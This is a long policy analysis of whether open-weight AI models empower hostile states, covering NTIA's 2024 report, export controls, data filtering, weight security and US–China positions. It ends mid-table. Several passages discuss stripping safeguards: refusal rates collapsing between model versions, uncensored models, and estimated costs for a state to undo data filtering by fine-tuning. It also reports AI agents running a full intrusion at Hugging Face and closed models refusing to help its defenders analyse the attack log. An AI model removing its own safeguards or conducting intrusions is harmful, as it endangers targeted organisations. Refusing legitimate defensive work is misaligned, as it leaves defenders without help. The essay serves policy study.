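In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, carried out the study and considered 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), recommended monitoring the risks but imposing no restrictions for now.

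NTIA counted only marginal risks. A risk had to be greater with public weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from models that people could already download, since nobody can recall those.

Few risks clearly met all three conditions on the evidence available in 2024. NTIA thought that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It was unsure how much models added to the risk from hacking, and expected this to depend on how skilled the attackers already were.

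NTIA warned that "countries of concern" could use American models to improve their armed forces and intelligence services, perhaps substantially. Public weights could also weaken US chip controls, because a country that downloads a finished model doesn't need the chips to train it. But NTIA could not tell how much these countries gained beyond what their own research would have produced, and it expected the answer to vary by country. It also noted that state-linked hackers had been using ChatGPT when they could have downloaded a model instead.

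Restrictions on publishing model weights would hold back safety research and might drive developers abroad. They would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters also argued that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as free speech.

NTIA recommended that the government choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and prepare possible responses. The government should consider restrictions once the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. NTIA also recommended measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. A restriction works best during that time, before anyone has published a model with the ability.

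An appendix shows how this might work for weapons, using a grid based on how much training a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person could get the materials. Restricting weights is always among the options if the model helps an average adult, but never if it helps only people with a specialised doctorate. NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration and designed it for lone attackers inside the United States. State weapons programmes employ many people with doctorates, so a government that used a similar grid for every risk could miss the help a model gives to states.

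NTIA admitted two weaknesses in its plan: the US government could not yet monitor many of these risks, and the evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release, when it would be too late.

### What has changed since 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration encouraged American companies to publish model weights and told the government to evaluate Chinese models. So the United States kept NTIA's conclusion, but it doesn't seem to have published the thresholds that were supposed to go with it.

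The time to prepare now looks short. The British institute estimates it at about four to seven months for hacking. The evidence of military interest is also much stronger than it was in 2024, when NTIA could say only that some foreign actors were experimenting. Analysts have since found tenders in which the Chinese military requests DeepSeek by name.

A bigger change is that the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. When NTIA wrote its report, many American open-weight models were better than most closed models built elsewhere, so the US government could at least choose whether to let rivals have them. An American rule about publishing weights would not stop a Russian or Iranian agency from downloading a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.

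NTIA's third condition has also become harder to meet. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are already public, so another model of similar ability would add little risk. A government that judged each release separately by this test could accept many small increases in risk that add up to a large one. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

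The second *International AI Safety Report*, from February 2026, calls the same difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The report weighs the weaker safeguards of open-weight models against their benefits for research and for people with few resources. It doesn't recommend a policy, because its purpose was to give an assessment of the evidence to governments that disagree about what to do.

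American monitoring of Chinese models has slowly improved. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of them, each weeks or months after the model's release. CAISI and its British counterpart then published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in the month it came out.

K3 also reopened the argument inside the Trump administration. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that officials weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. But David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open source competition". He also saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do not refuse, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He cited 15 serious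 security bugs that K3 had fixed after American models refused, though this claim came from a single developer.

### What intelligence agencies have published

Intelligence agencies' public assessments are short and rarely separate open-weight models from closed ones. The US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025 judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to overtake the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models for fake news, false personas and other deception. The 2026 edition, as Dario Amodei quotes it on Anthropic's website, warned that other powers' progress in AI was challenging America's economic and security advantages.

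In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, expected that until 2027 only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to get the most out of AI in advanced hacking. It expected most other attackers to adapt commercial and open-source models, and thought capable open-source models would probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

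The centre also thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The state-linked operations of 2026 mostly fit that forecast, since people still chose the targets or gave instructions. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits it least well, because AI agents carried out the whole attack, although they did not work for a state.

Some agencies worry more about what Chinese models tell people. Remler cites a report in which Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about Estonia. This is a risk to people who use Chinese models and has little to do with how a state could use an uncensored one.

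### Judging models by what they can do

Daniel Remler, a former State Department official now at CNAS, thinks Washington pays too much attention to how far Chinese models trail American ones. In *Red Lines*, he argues that officials become complacent when the gap grows and defeatist when it shrinks. Neither reaction helps much when a Chinese model can already break into a hospital's network, because the hospital is in danger even if an American model could do it faster.

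He illustrates this by plotting the results of one hacking benchmark in two ways. The first chart shows American models pulling further ahead. The second marks rough levels of danger, from basic exploitation to complex autonomous operations, and shows Chinese models becoming more dangerous even as they fall behind American ones. He acknowledges that the testers ran the models with different software, which affects the scores.

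Remler also distinguishes two ways Chinese AI could threaten the United States. First, the Chinese state could use it directly, for example in military planning, surveillance or propaganda. Second, Chinese models are spreading around the world, which he thinks could benefit China even if Beijing does nothing. This second threat includes what he calls "proxy empowerment", where hostile states and other groups can download capable models with weak guardrails and use them for hacking or weapons work.

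His best example of direct use is GoLaxy, a Beijing company whose internal documents leaked. The documents describe a system built on DeepSeek that drew up psychological profiles, invented online personas and ran influence campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company's clients included Chinese military and intelligence bodies, among them the army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. The documents are stronger evidence than a tender because they describe a working product and its customers, but they do not show that GoLaxy had to remove any refusals.

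On the spread of models, Remler has good evidence that safeguards are unreliable but much less evidence about who has exploited this weakness. On one test of harmful biology questions, refusal rates fell from 98% to 6% between versions of Tencent's models, and from 96% to 7% between versions of ByteDance's. The rates recovered after public benchmarks revealed the drop, and Remler suspects that developers add safety measures to match published scores. He writes that Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers "stand to benefit", which is a reasonable forecast rather than a report of something that has happened.

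His approach measures something different from NTIA's. A threshold can show that a model is dangerous, but not how much it adds to what a particular state can already do. China's best hackers, for example, could run complicated intrusions long before DeepSeek existed. A government would probably want to use a threshold to decide which models to investigate and an estimate of marginal risk to decide how much to worry.

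Remler also attributes the most significant risks to the nature of the Chinese Communist Party. That explanation fits surveillance or a company's duty to help the intelligence services, but it fits proxy empowerment less well, because Iran could misuse an American open-weight model in the same way. He accepts that some of the risks come with any capable model that lacks adequate safeguards.

### The warning about unskilled users

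In a May 2025 article, The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's online journal, called uncensored models an urgent threat to global security. The article mainly argues that these models give unskilled people something like a team of experts. Someone who could never have written malware can ask a model to write it on an ordinary computer with no internet connection, without any company knowing.

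People who don't want to run a model themselves can use an online service that does it for them. Some of these services accept cryptocurrency, promise to keep no records and advertise how rarely their models refuse requests. A small hacking group that works for a state could use such a service, though it would have to trust the service's owner.

The article gives no example of an attack that an uncensored model made possible, and the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. Later evidence supports the warning more strongly for hacking than for biology. GLM-5.3 can carry out parts of an intrusion that used to need an expert. In biology, the one randomised laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices, though it tested models from mid-2025.

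A government with a professional hacking service doesn't need a model to replace missing skills. But governments also use contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, who may gain the most from uncensored models. The Strategist calls deleting models from public sites "largely symbolic" but still argues that governments should make the models harder to get. Both views could be right, since a small obstacle may discourage a casual user but have no effect on an army.

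### The industry's defence of open weights

American technology companies published a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July 2026, a few days after reports that officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. The first version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the security company CrowdStrike. PPC Land later counted 77.

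The signatories agree that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Outsiders can also study an open-weight model and find its faults.

Nvidia and the other signatories also argue that attackers can steal or misuse closed models, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders don't notice. If a society depends on a few of them, one failure could affect everyone, so the signatories see a variety of models as a form of security. This is a serious argument, since Chinese and Russian groups used Claude, a closed model, for some of the best-documented attacks of the past two years.

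The letter refers to "attackers" in general and does not discuss military use by China or any other state. Its argument is mostly about computer security. It would be much harder to argue that public weights help people defend themselves against a new nerve agent or a swarm of drones.

### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

The signatories could point to an attack on Hugging Face that same month. Intruders uploaded a malicious dataset and used it to run their own code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend, they collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run entirely by AI agents, with a log of more than 17,000 events.

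To analyse this log, the staff had to submit the attackers' real commands and malicious code. Closed models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable as examples.

So the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, without sending the stolen passwords in the log outside the company. Together, the AI tools did in hours what would usually have taken days. Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) say GLM-5.2 also helped detect the attack. Hugging Face itself credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis afterwards. It says AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm but doesn't name the model.

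The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence on whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. The attackers were agents from OpenAI, one of the leading developers of closed models, so nobody can blame the attack on public weights. We also don't know how the staff would have managed if a closed developer had given them access without the usual restrictions. Such access would have avoided the refusals, but they would still have had to send their passwords to another company.

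Hugging Face also has a commercial interest, because its business is hosting open-weight models, but its conclusion was modest. It advised defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models.

### Amodei's reply, and who stands to profit

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Amodei, its chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He described open-weight models without dangerous abilities as a public good.

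He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This fear doesn't depend on whether that government publishes the weights. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry.

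Misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks comes second on his list. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones here, wherever they come from. But he thinks banning American companies from using them would not help, because those companies are not the likely attackers. He prefers chip controls, action against distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

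Anthropic's chief executive also rejects the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely, especially in biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wants developers to test this before releasing a model, not assume the answer.

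Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models, Dell sells the servers, and Meta and Mistral publish weights. Companies such as Perplexity and Replit build products on other developers' models, so they benefit when those models are cheap. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Kimi K3 competes with them at a much lower price. Amodei says he opposes a ban and points out that it would have protected American AI companies. But chip controls and action against distillation would also slow his Chinese competitors, and the controls would cost Nvidia sales.

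Commercial interest doesn't explain every position. Axios lists OpenAI and Google among the signatories, though both earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. Three months after CrowdStrike signed, its analysts were tracing attacks on more than 200 organisations by hackers who had mostly used DeepSeek. Commercial interests are still a good reason to prefer evidence from people who don't sell models or chips, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

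### What the Chinese government says

Beijing presents open-weight AI as a benefit to the world, especially to poorer countries. Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without attaching conditions, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based there.

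Other parts of the government are more careful. The planning ministry has linked the sharing of open-source AI to compliance checks, and the national standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. Homeland Security Newswire suggests that an organisation that spreads Chinese models abroad could also ration them. Some governments already rely on these models. Singapore's national model is based on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese model that received government money turned out to be based on DeepSeek.

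China acknowledges the danger of misuse, but mainly by others. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for cooperation against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. It asks states, especially the major powers, only to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI. A Chinese safety framework from 2025 warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. As Remler notes, it also treats "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk, so Chinese officials' idea of safety includes political control.

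The Chinese government has not publicly explained how its army uses models such as DeepSeek. Chinese officials describe American AI as the threat, as the security minister did in September 2026. The shared concern about terrorists and biological weapons may leave some room for agreement. Amodei, a critic of the Chinese government, thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

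### Does a state need public weights?

Publishing a model's weights adds little to what a state can do if that state can get an equally good model another way. This seems largely true of China. Its companies train models close to the best American ones, and the government could ask for a private copy. If Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped publishing, the Chinese army would probably still get their models, but foreign governments would not.

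States can also use language models in war without public weights, if a supplier will sell them access to a closed model. Remler cites reports that American forces used Claude to help select targets in Iran in 2026, in a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

Still, downloading DeepSeek is convenient even in China, because an army laboratory or small contractor can do it without asking the company's permission or waiting for a ministry to arrange access. The tenders show units doing roughly this, although they could presumably have asked for something more exclusive. Public weights may therefore speed up the Chinese military's experiments without determining what it can eventually build.

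Russia, Iran and North Korea depend much more on publicly released model weights, because none of them seems able to train a model near the frontier. They can still misuse closed models, as Russian and Iranian-linked hackers have, but they can't run Claude on a classified network or retrain it on their own secret data.

Analysts may eventually get a better answer if Chinese companies start to keep their best models closed. They could then check whether military tenders specify the closed versions or continue to specify the older public ones, and whether Russian and Iranian systems fall behind.

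### Is the spread to weaker states the bigger problem?

Remler worries about both China's own use of AI and the spread of Chinese models. Amodei is much more concerned about China's own use. Part of this disagreement is about values, since people who fear a permanent shift in world power will care most about China, while those who fear a sudden attack may care more about a reckless government with less to lose.

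The remaining disagreement is about quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose a strong service runs 1,000 hacking operations a year and AI lets it run 20% more, while a weak service runs 50 and AI lets it run three times as many. The strong service adds 200 operations and the weak one adds only 100, although the weak one grows by a much larger proportion. In this invented example, which service gains most depends on whether you count added operations or proportional growth. The comparison would change again if the weak service's new operations were much more destructive, or if three or four weak services gained at once.

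Chinese groups carried out most of the known attacks with open-weight models, and Chinese military researchers made most of the known adaptations of such models. This may partly be because analysts have looked much harder at China, and because China had many hackers before they used AI. Among the weaker states, the clearest example is the Russian propaganda network CopyCop, which used uncensored versions of an American model. There is no public case of an Iranian or North Korean service using an adapted Chinese model for a serious attack.

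That absence is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable open-weight models are a few months old. The biological risk is even less certain. Most studies of AI and biological weapons are about lone attackers or small groups, and Remler asks for more research on small and medium-sized authoritarian states. Such a state might have a laboratory and a few trained scientists but lack specialists for one or two steps in making a weapon, and a model could plausibly help with those.

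### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more probably depends on whether the threat is hacking or biology, and on how rich the defender is. In hacking, both sides can use a model to find the same flaw. Open-weight models are currently better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which should favour defenders who act quickly. A well-run company can scan its code with GLM-5.3 and fix the flaws it finds before releasing a product, so attackers never see them.

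Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Vapor Panda got into a Greek government body partly by using keys from a 2022 file, and nobody seems to have replaced those keys. A defensive model would not have helped an organisation that doesn't act on old warnings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects a growing divide between systems that keep up with AI-assisted attackers and a large number that don't.

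A state attacker has the patience to look for organisations on the wrong side of that divide. But intelligence services also save unknown software flaws for important targets, and each flaw becomes worthless when a defender finds and fixes it. If thousands of programmers use open-weight models to fix flaws in their software, the most advanced services could lose part of their stock, while weaker services gain tools they never had. Nobody outside those services knows how large the loss would be.

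NTIA made a related argument for public weights in 2024, saying that to rehearse a realistic attack, defenders need the same kind of model that a foreign service would use. It added that many developers do their most effective defensive work internally, so public weights are not the only way to protect people.

Amodei's argument seems stronger in biology. A virus can spread faster than a government can distribute a vaccine, and defenders can't patch people like software. But a contagious weapon also endangers the country that releases it, which gives most governments a reason for restraint that a terrorist group might not have. A state would probably be more interested in an agent that doesn't spread between people, such as anthrax or a toxin, which would give the attacker less of an advantage in speed.

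Researchers could collect much better evidence about hacking than they have now. Each time a stronger open-weight model is released, they could record how quickly defenders fix the flaws it can find and how quickly attackers start exploiting them. Much of the data exists, because security companies already track how quickly attackers exploit newly announced flaws. For a similar comparison in biology, researchers would have to rely on exercises and controlled laboratory studies, because waiting for a real attack would be too dangerous.

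## Which measures could limit the spread, and do they work against a state?

No single measure would keep an unrestricted model from a determined state. Chip controls make it harder to train a strong model, and good security makes it harder to steal one, but the cheapest route is to adapt a model that anyone can download. Governments can't recall weights that are already public, so they can only try to limit what future published models can do or better protect the likely targets of attacks. Most of these measures would affect Russia, Iran and North Korea more than China, which has its own AI developers.

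### Chip export controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips. In January 2026 it loosened its rules on selling certain chips to China, judging licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and attaches security requirements to the sales. In November BIS tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries because they can't buy them.

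Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give companies from listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The list has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's advertised speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed it. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia are more than 100 times the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

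BIS tried to block some obvious ways around the rule. It expects suppliers to find out who owns a data centre's customers, and it counts linked data centres as one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a company from a listed country. BIS now also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on.

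However, the rule doesn't cover chips in data centres inside the United States, and it may be open to a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without the bill.

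Even if the courts uphold the rule, it will do little to limit adaptation. Running at 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would need about four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 and about 52 years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the same chips have enough computing power to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in under half a minute. H200s have the same processing score, and 758 of them could run 47 copies of Kimi K3. A single copy would need 16 H200s, or about 2% of the limit.

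Other American rules forbid supplying chips for military-intelligence purposes. In May 2025, BIS warned data centres that training a model for a Chinese company could be a sign of such use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). But a front company renting two servers for ordinary-looking work might attract little attention.

For China, chip controls make large training runs slower and more expensive. They aren't meant to stop such runs altogether, since the 400,000 H200s Beijing has approved for purchase would have more than 500 times the computing power of the November limit. The controls probably hinder Russia, Iran and North Korea more, because these countries can't make comparable chips. But all three can still download a model instead of training one.

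### The American control on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule that controlled weights directly. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model to any country if training had taken at least 10²⁶ FLOP. BIS would normally have refused a licence for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the threshold, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

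The BIS rule exempted published weights, so it would not have affected a military laboratory adapting Llama or DeepSeek. BIS had little choice, because it makes little sense to require a licence to export a file that anyone can download. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the most powerful open-weight model, so each larger open release would have exempted more closed models. The rule might have stopped a company from installing its best model on a server in a hostile country, but it would not have stopped someone from stealing the model.

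The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 regulation formally removed the rule, including its control on weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models, though it later lifted the restrictions (KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). The restrictions limited who could use the models through Anthropic's service but had no effect on anyone running an open-weight model.

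### China's draft export ban

When BIS issued its rule on model weights, China's commerce ministry called it a misuse of export controls, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

China would ban some exports completely. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that these include AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. KSL also lists AI agents designed for national defence and the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

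Other exports would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that this would apply to the weights and core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. No Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold by 20 October, but Kimi K3 and three others had passed the parameter threshold.

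A model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has fewer than two trillion parameters, yet CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out. The top-ten condition might cover a model like that, although rankings often disagree. Developers could also avoid the rule by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters, or by publishing larger ones before the rule becomes final.

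The proposal was still a draft when Ding and Anderson wrote on 17 November, two days after the public consultation closed. One part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. MiniMax confirmed this for some of its recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the state media report did not identify any models.

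The draft also has large exemptions. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and foreigners could keep using Chinese models through their developers' online services. For new open-source work, the ministry promises measures such as automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft's effect will therefore depend largely on whether officials treat a general-purpose model that can write exploits as an attack tool or as ordinary open-source software.

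An export ban would not restrict China's own army, but if officials applied it strictly, it could deprive Russia, Iran and North Korea of the next strong Chinese hacking model. A licensing system would let Beijing supply a friendly government and refuse others. The ministry says it is worried about "non-state actors or malicious entities", but Charles Li of TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets.

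### What developers hold back

Some Chinese developers have started to limit their models without waiting for the final rule. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, so customers can't download the full version or modify it. Withholding the weights does more against a foreign state than any safeguard inside a published model, because the state has no weights to adapt. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a closed model brings customers to its own service. The Chinese government could presumably still ask Alibaba for a copy.

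Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro and has given more detail about how. It found hacking material in the text used midway through training and in the training tasks that followed. Moonshot removed this material from both but kept general programming.

To measure the effect of these precautions, Moonshot also trained a test version without them. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, that version scored 90.5% and the published model 81.0%, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The published model failed twice as often but still earned most of the marks. Moonshot promised only not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so a model could match the best existing ones at hacking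 and still meet that standard.

### Data filtering, and how a state could undo it

Unlike refusal training, data filtering is meant to stop a model from learning dangerous things. Before training, developers use software to find and remove documents on topics such as making viruses more infectious. Casper and colleagues cite a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

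Filtering seems to work best when developers remove material on a whole scientific field. It has substantially reduced what some models know about biological weapons, but it works less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness. The method also matters, since one attempt with gpt-oss had little effect. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. That may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro lost so little of its hacking ability, since a model that understands programming well already knows much of what it needs to find flaws in software.

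The main advantage of filtering training data is that it lasts longer than other safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters without text related to biological threats. The models still resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the subject. The *Singapore Consensus*, a July 2026 statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, calls filtering the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release.

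But 300 million tokens is not much for a state. Fine-tuning a model of that size on that much text takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one A100 could do in 28 hours for less than $60. A laboratory could do a thousand times as much training for less than $60,000. Finding enough good material might be harder, but a weapons programme has its own records and staff who can write more. It can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied this way.

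Hacking ability is probably easier to restore than knowledge of biology, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. A state could have Kimi K3.1 Pro practise on software flaws, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, to recover the ability Moonshot removed. This would take more computing power than simple fine-tuning, but China has plenty, and Russia probably has enough for a smaller model.

Iran and North Korea would find it harder, but they could skip the work and download GLM-5.3. Filtering one model doesn't affect equally capable models that are already public. Filtering is more likely to hinder a small contractor who wants a future model to work immediately. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg the method was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but not perfect.

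### Staged release and hosting platforms

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if it finds no serious problem. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a short version of this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a stricter version, in which a developer would have to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it more openly.

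Z.ai has since helped write guidance for other developers, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends more cautious safety limits for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them after release. It also predicts that misuse of the largest ones will come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes expertise and a lot of computing power. States fit that description better than most criminals do.

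Delaying a release gives defenders time to fix flaws but doesn't change what a state can do once the weights are out. But if a developer decides after testing never to publish the weights, weaker states can't get that model unless they can steal it.

Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face could remove models altered to stop refusing requests, or hide them from searches. This would somewhat hinder a hacking group that depends on other people's modifications. But a state can modify the original model on its own, or use another site such as Alibaba's ModelScope, which doesn't have to follow an American platform's decisions. Platforms can probably do more good by scanning for malware, which protects the people who download models.

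Licence terms are weaker still, as Özcan and colleagues note with the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models.

### Distillation and theft

Developers of closed models can make distillation harder by banning suspicious accounts, checking who their customers are and sharing warnings with one another. They can also hide a model's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. These measures make a large campaign more expensive, but it is still hard to stop one that uses relay services and networks of ordinary-looking accounts. They don't work when a state distills an open-weight model on its own servers.

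CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) argues that the United States should go further and "go on offense" against Chinese developers. It attributes their progress to smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation. Acting against all three would probably slow the training of new Chinese models more than acting against distillation alone. If it also slowed public releases, Russia, Iran and North Korea would have weaker models to adapt, though the models they have already downloaded would keep working.

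Good security could prevent a state from stealing a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand the most important operations of the most capable states. Developers can give fewer employees access to the weights, watch those employees more closely, and limit how much data can leave the machines that store them.

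Limiting how fast data can be sent out works because the model files are so large. If a stolen model were as big as Kimi K3's 1.56 TB download, sending it out would take about 144 days at one megabit a second, but less than a day and a half at 100 megabits a second. Such a limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and the public has no good way to check how well companies protect their weights. But secure storage is one of the few measures here that could deny China something it can't easily get at home.

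### Limits on buying Chinese models

A government can forbid its agencies or suppliers to use Chinese models. This may protect them from hidden behaviour, insecure code or the loss of data to a service in China, but it does not stop anyone else from using the models. Chinese and Iranian military units can still use DeepSeek if an American agency bans it.

A ban on Chinese models might reduce their developers' income, but mainly from paid services, since anyone can download the weights for free. CNAS rejects both a general ban and a policy of ignoring the models' risks. It also complains that Chinese models are displacing American open-weight ones. If American companies switched back, American developers might benefit, but hostile states could download the American models too.

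### Faster repairs and talks with China

Defensive measures work the same way however a state got its model. If a hospital fixes a flaw in its network, a hacker can't exploit that flaw, whether they use GLM-5.3, a stolen copy of Claude or no AI at all. The *Singapore Consensus* made society's ability to withstand attacks a separate research priority in 2026 because prevention was not enough.

According to the same document, new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, so repairing flaws may now be harder than finding them. For biological weapons, the document suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA worldwide. Screening could stop a small group, but a state laboratory might make its own DNA.

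Talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with dangers other than the spread of unrestricted AI models. The two governments have committed to keeping humans in command of nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they launched a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. KSL reports that they have also made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The system could help them avoid mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not restrict the models their armies can build.

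The United States and China could try to agree that their companies will not publish models above a certain level of danger. This would be easier to check than a limit on secret military training, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model's weights. It would probably hold back Russia, Iran and North Korea more than any measure the United States could take alone, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Both governments would keep the most dangerous models for themselves, which might make the agreement easier for them to accept. But it would sacrifice many of the benefits of open weights, and there is no public sign that the two countries are negotiating such an agreement.

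The table compares the measures across the four routes to an unrestricted model.

| Measure | Training from scratch | Adapting an open-weight model | Distillation | Stealing closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Slow China; keep weaker states far from the frontier | Little effect | Little effect on small models | No effect on the theft |
| US control on closed weights (withdrawn) | None | None, since it exempted public weights | None | Little; thieves don't seek licences |
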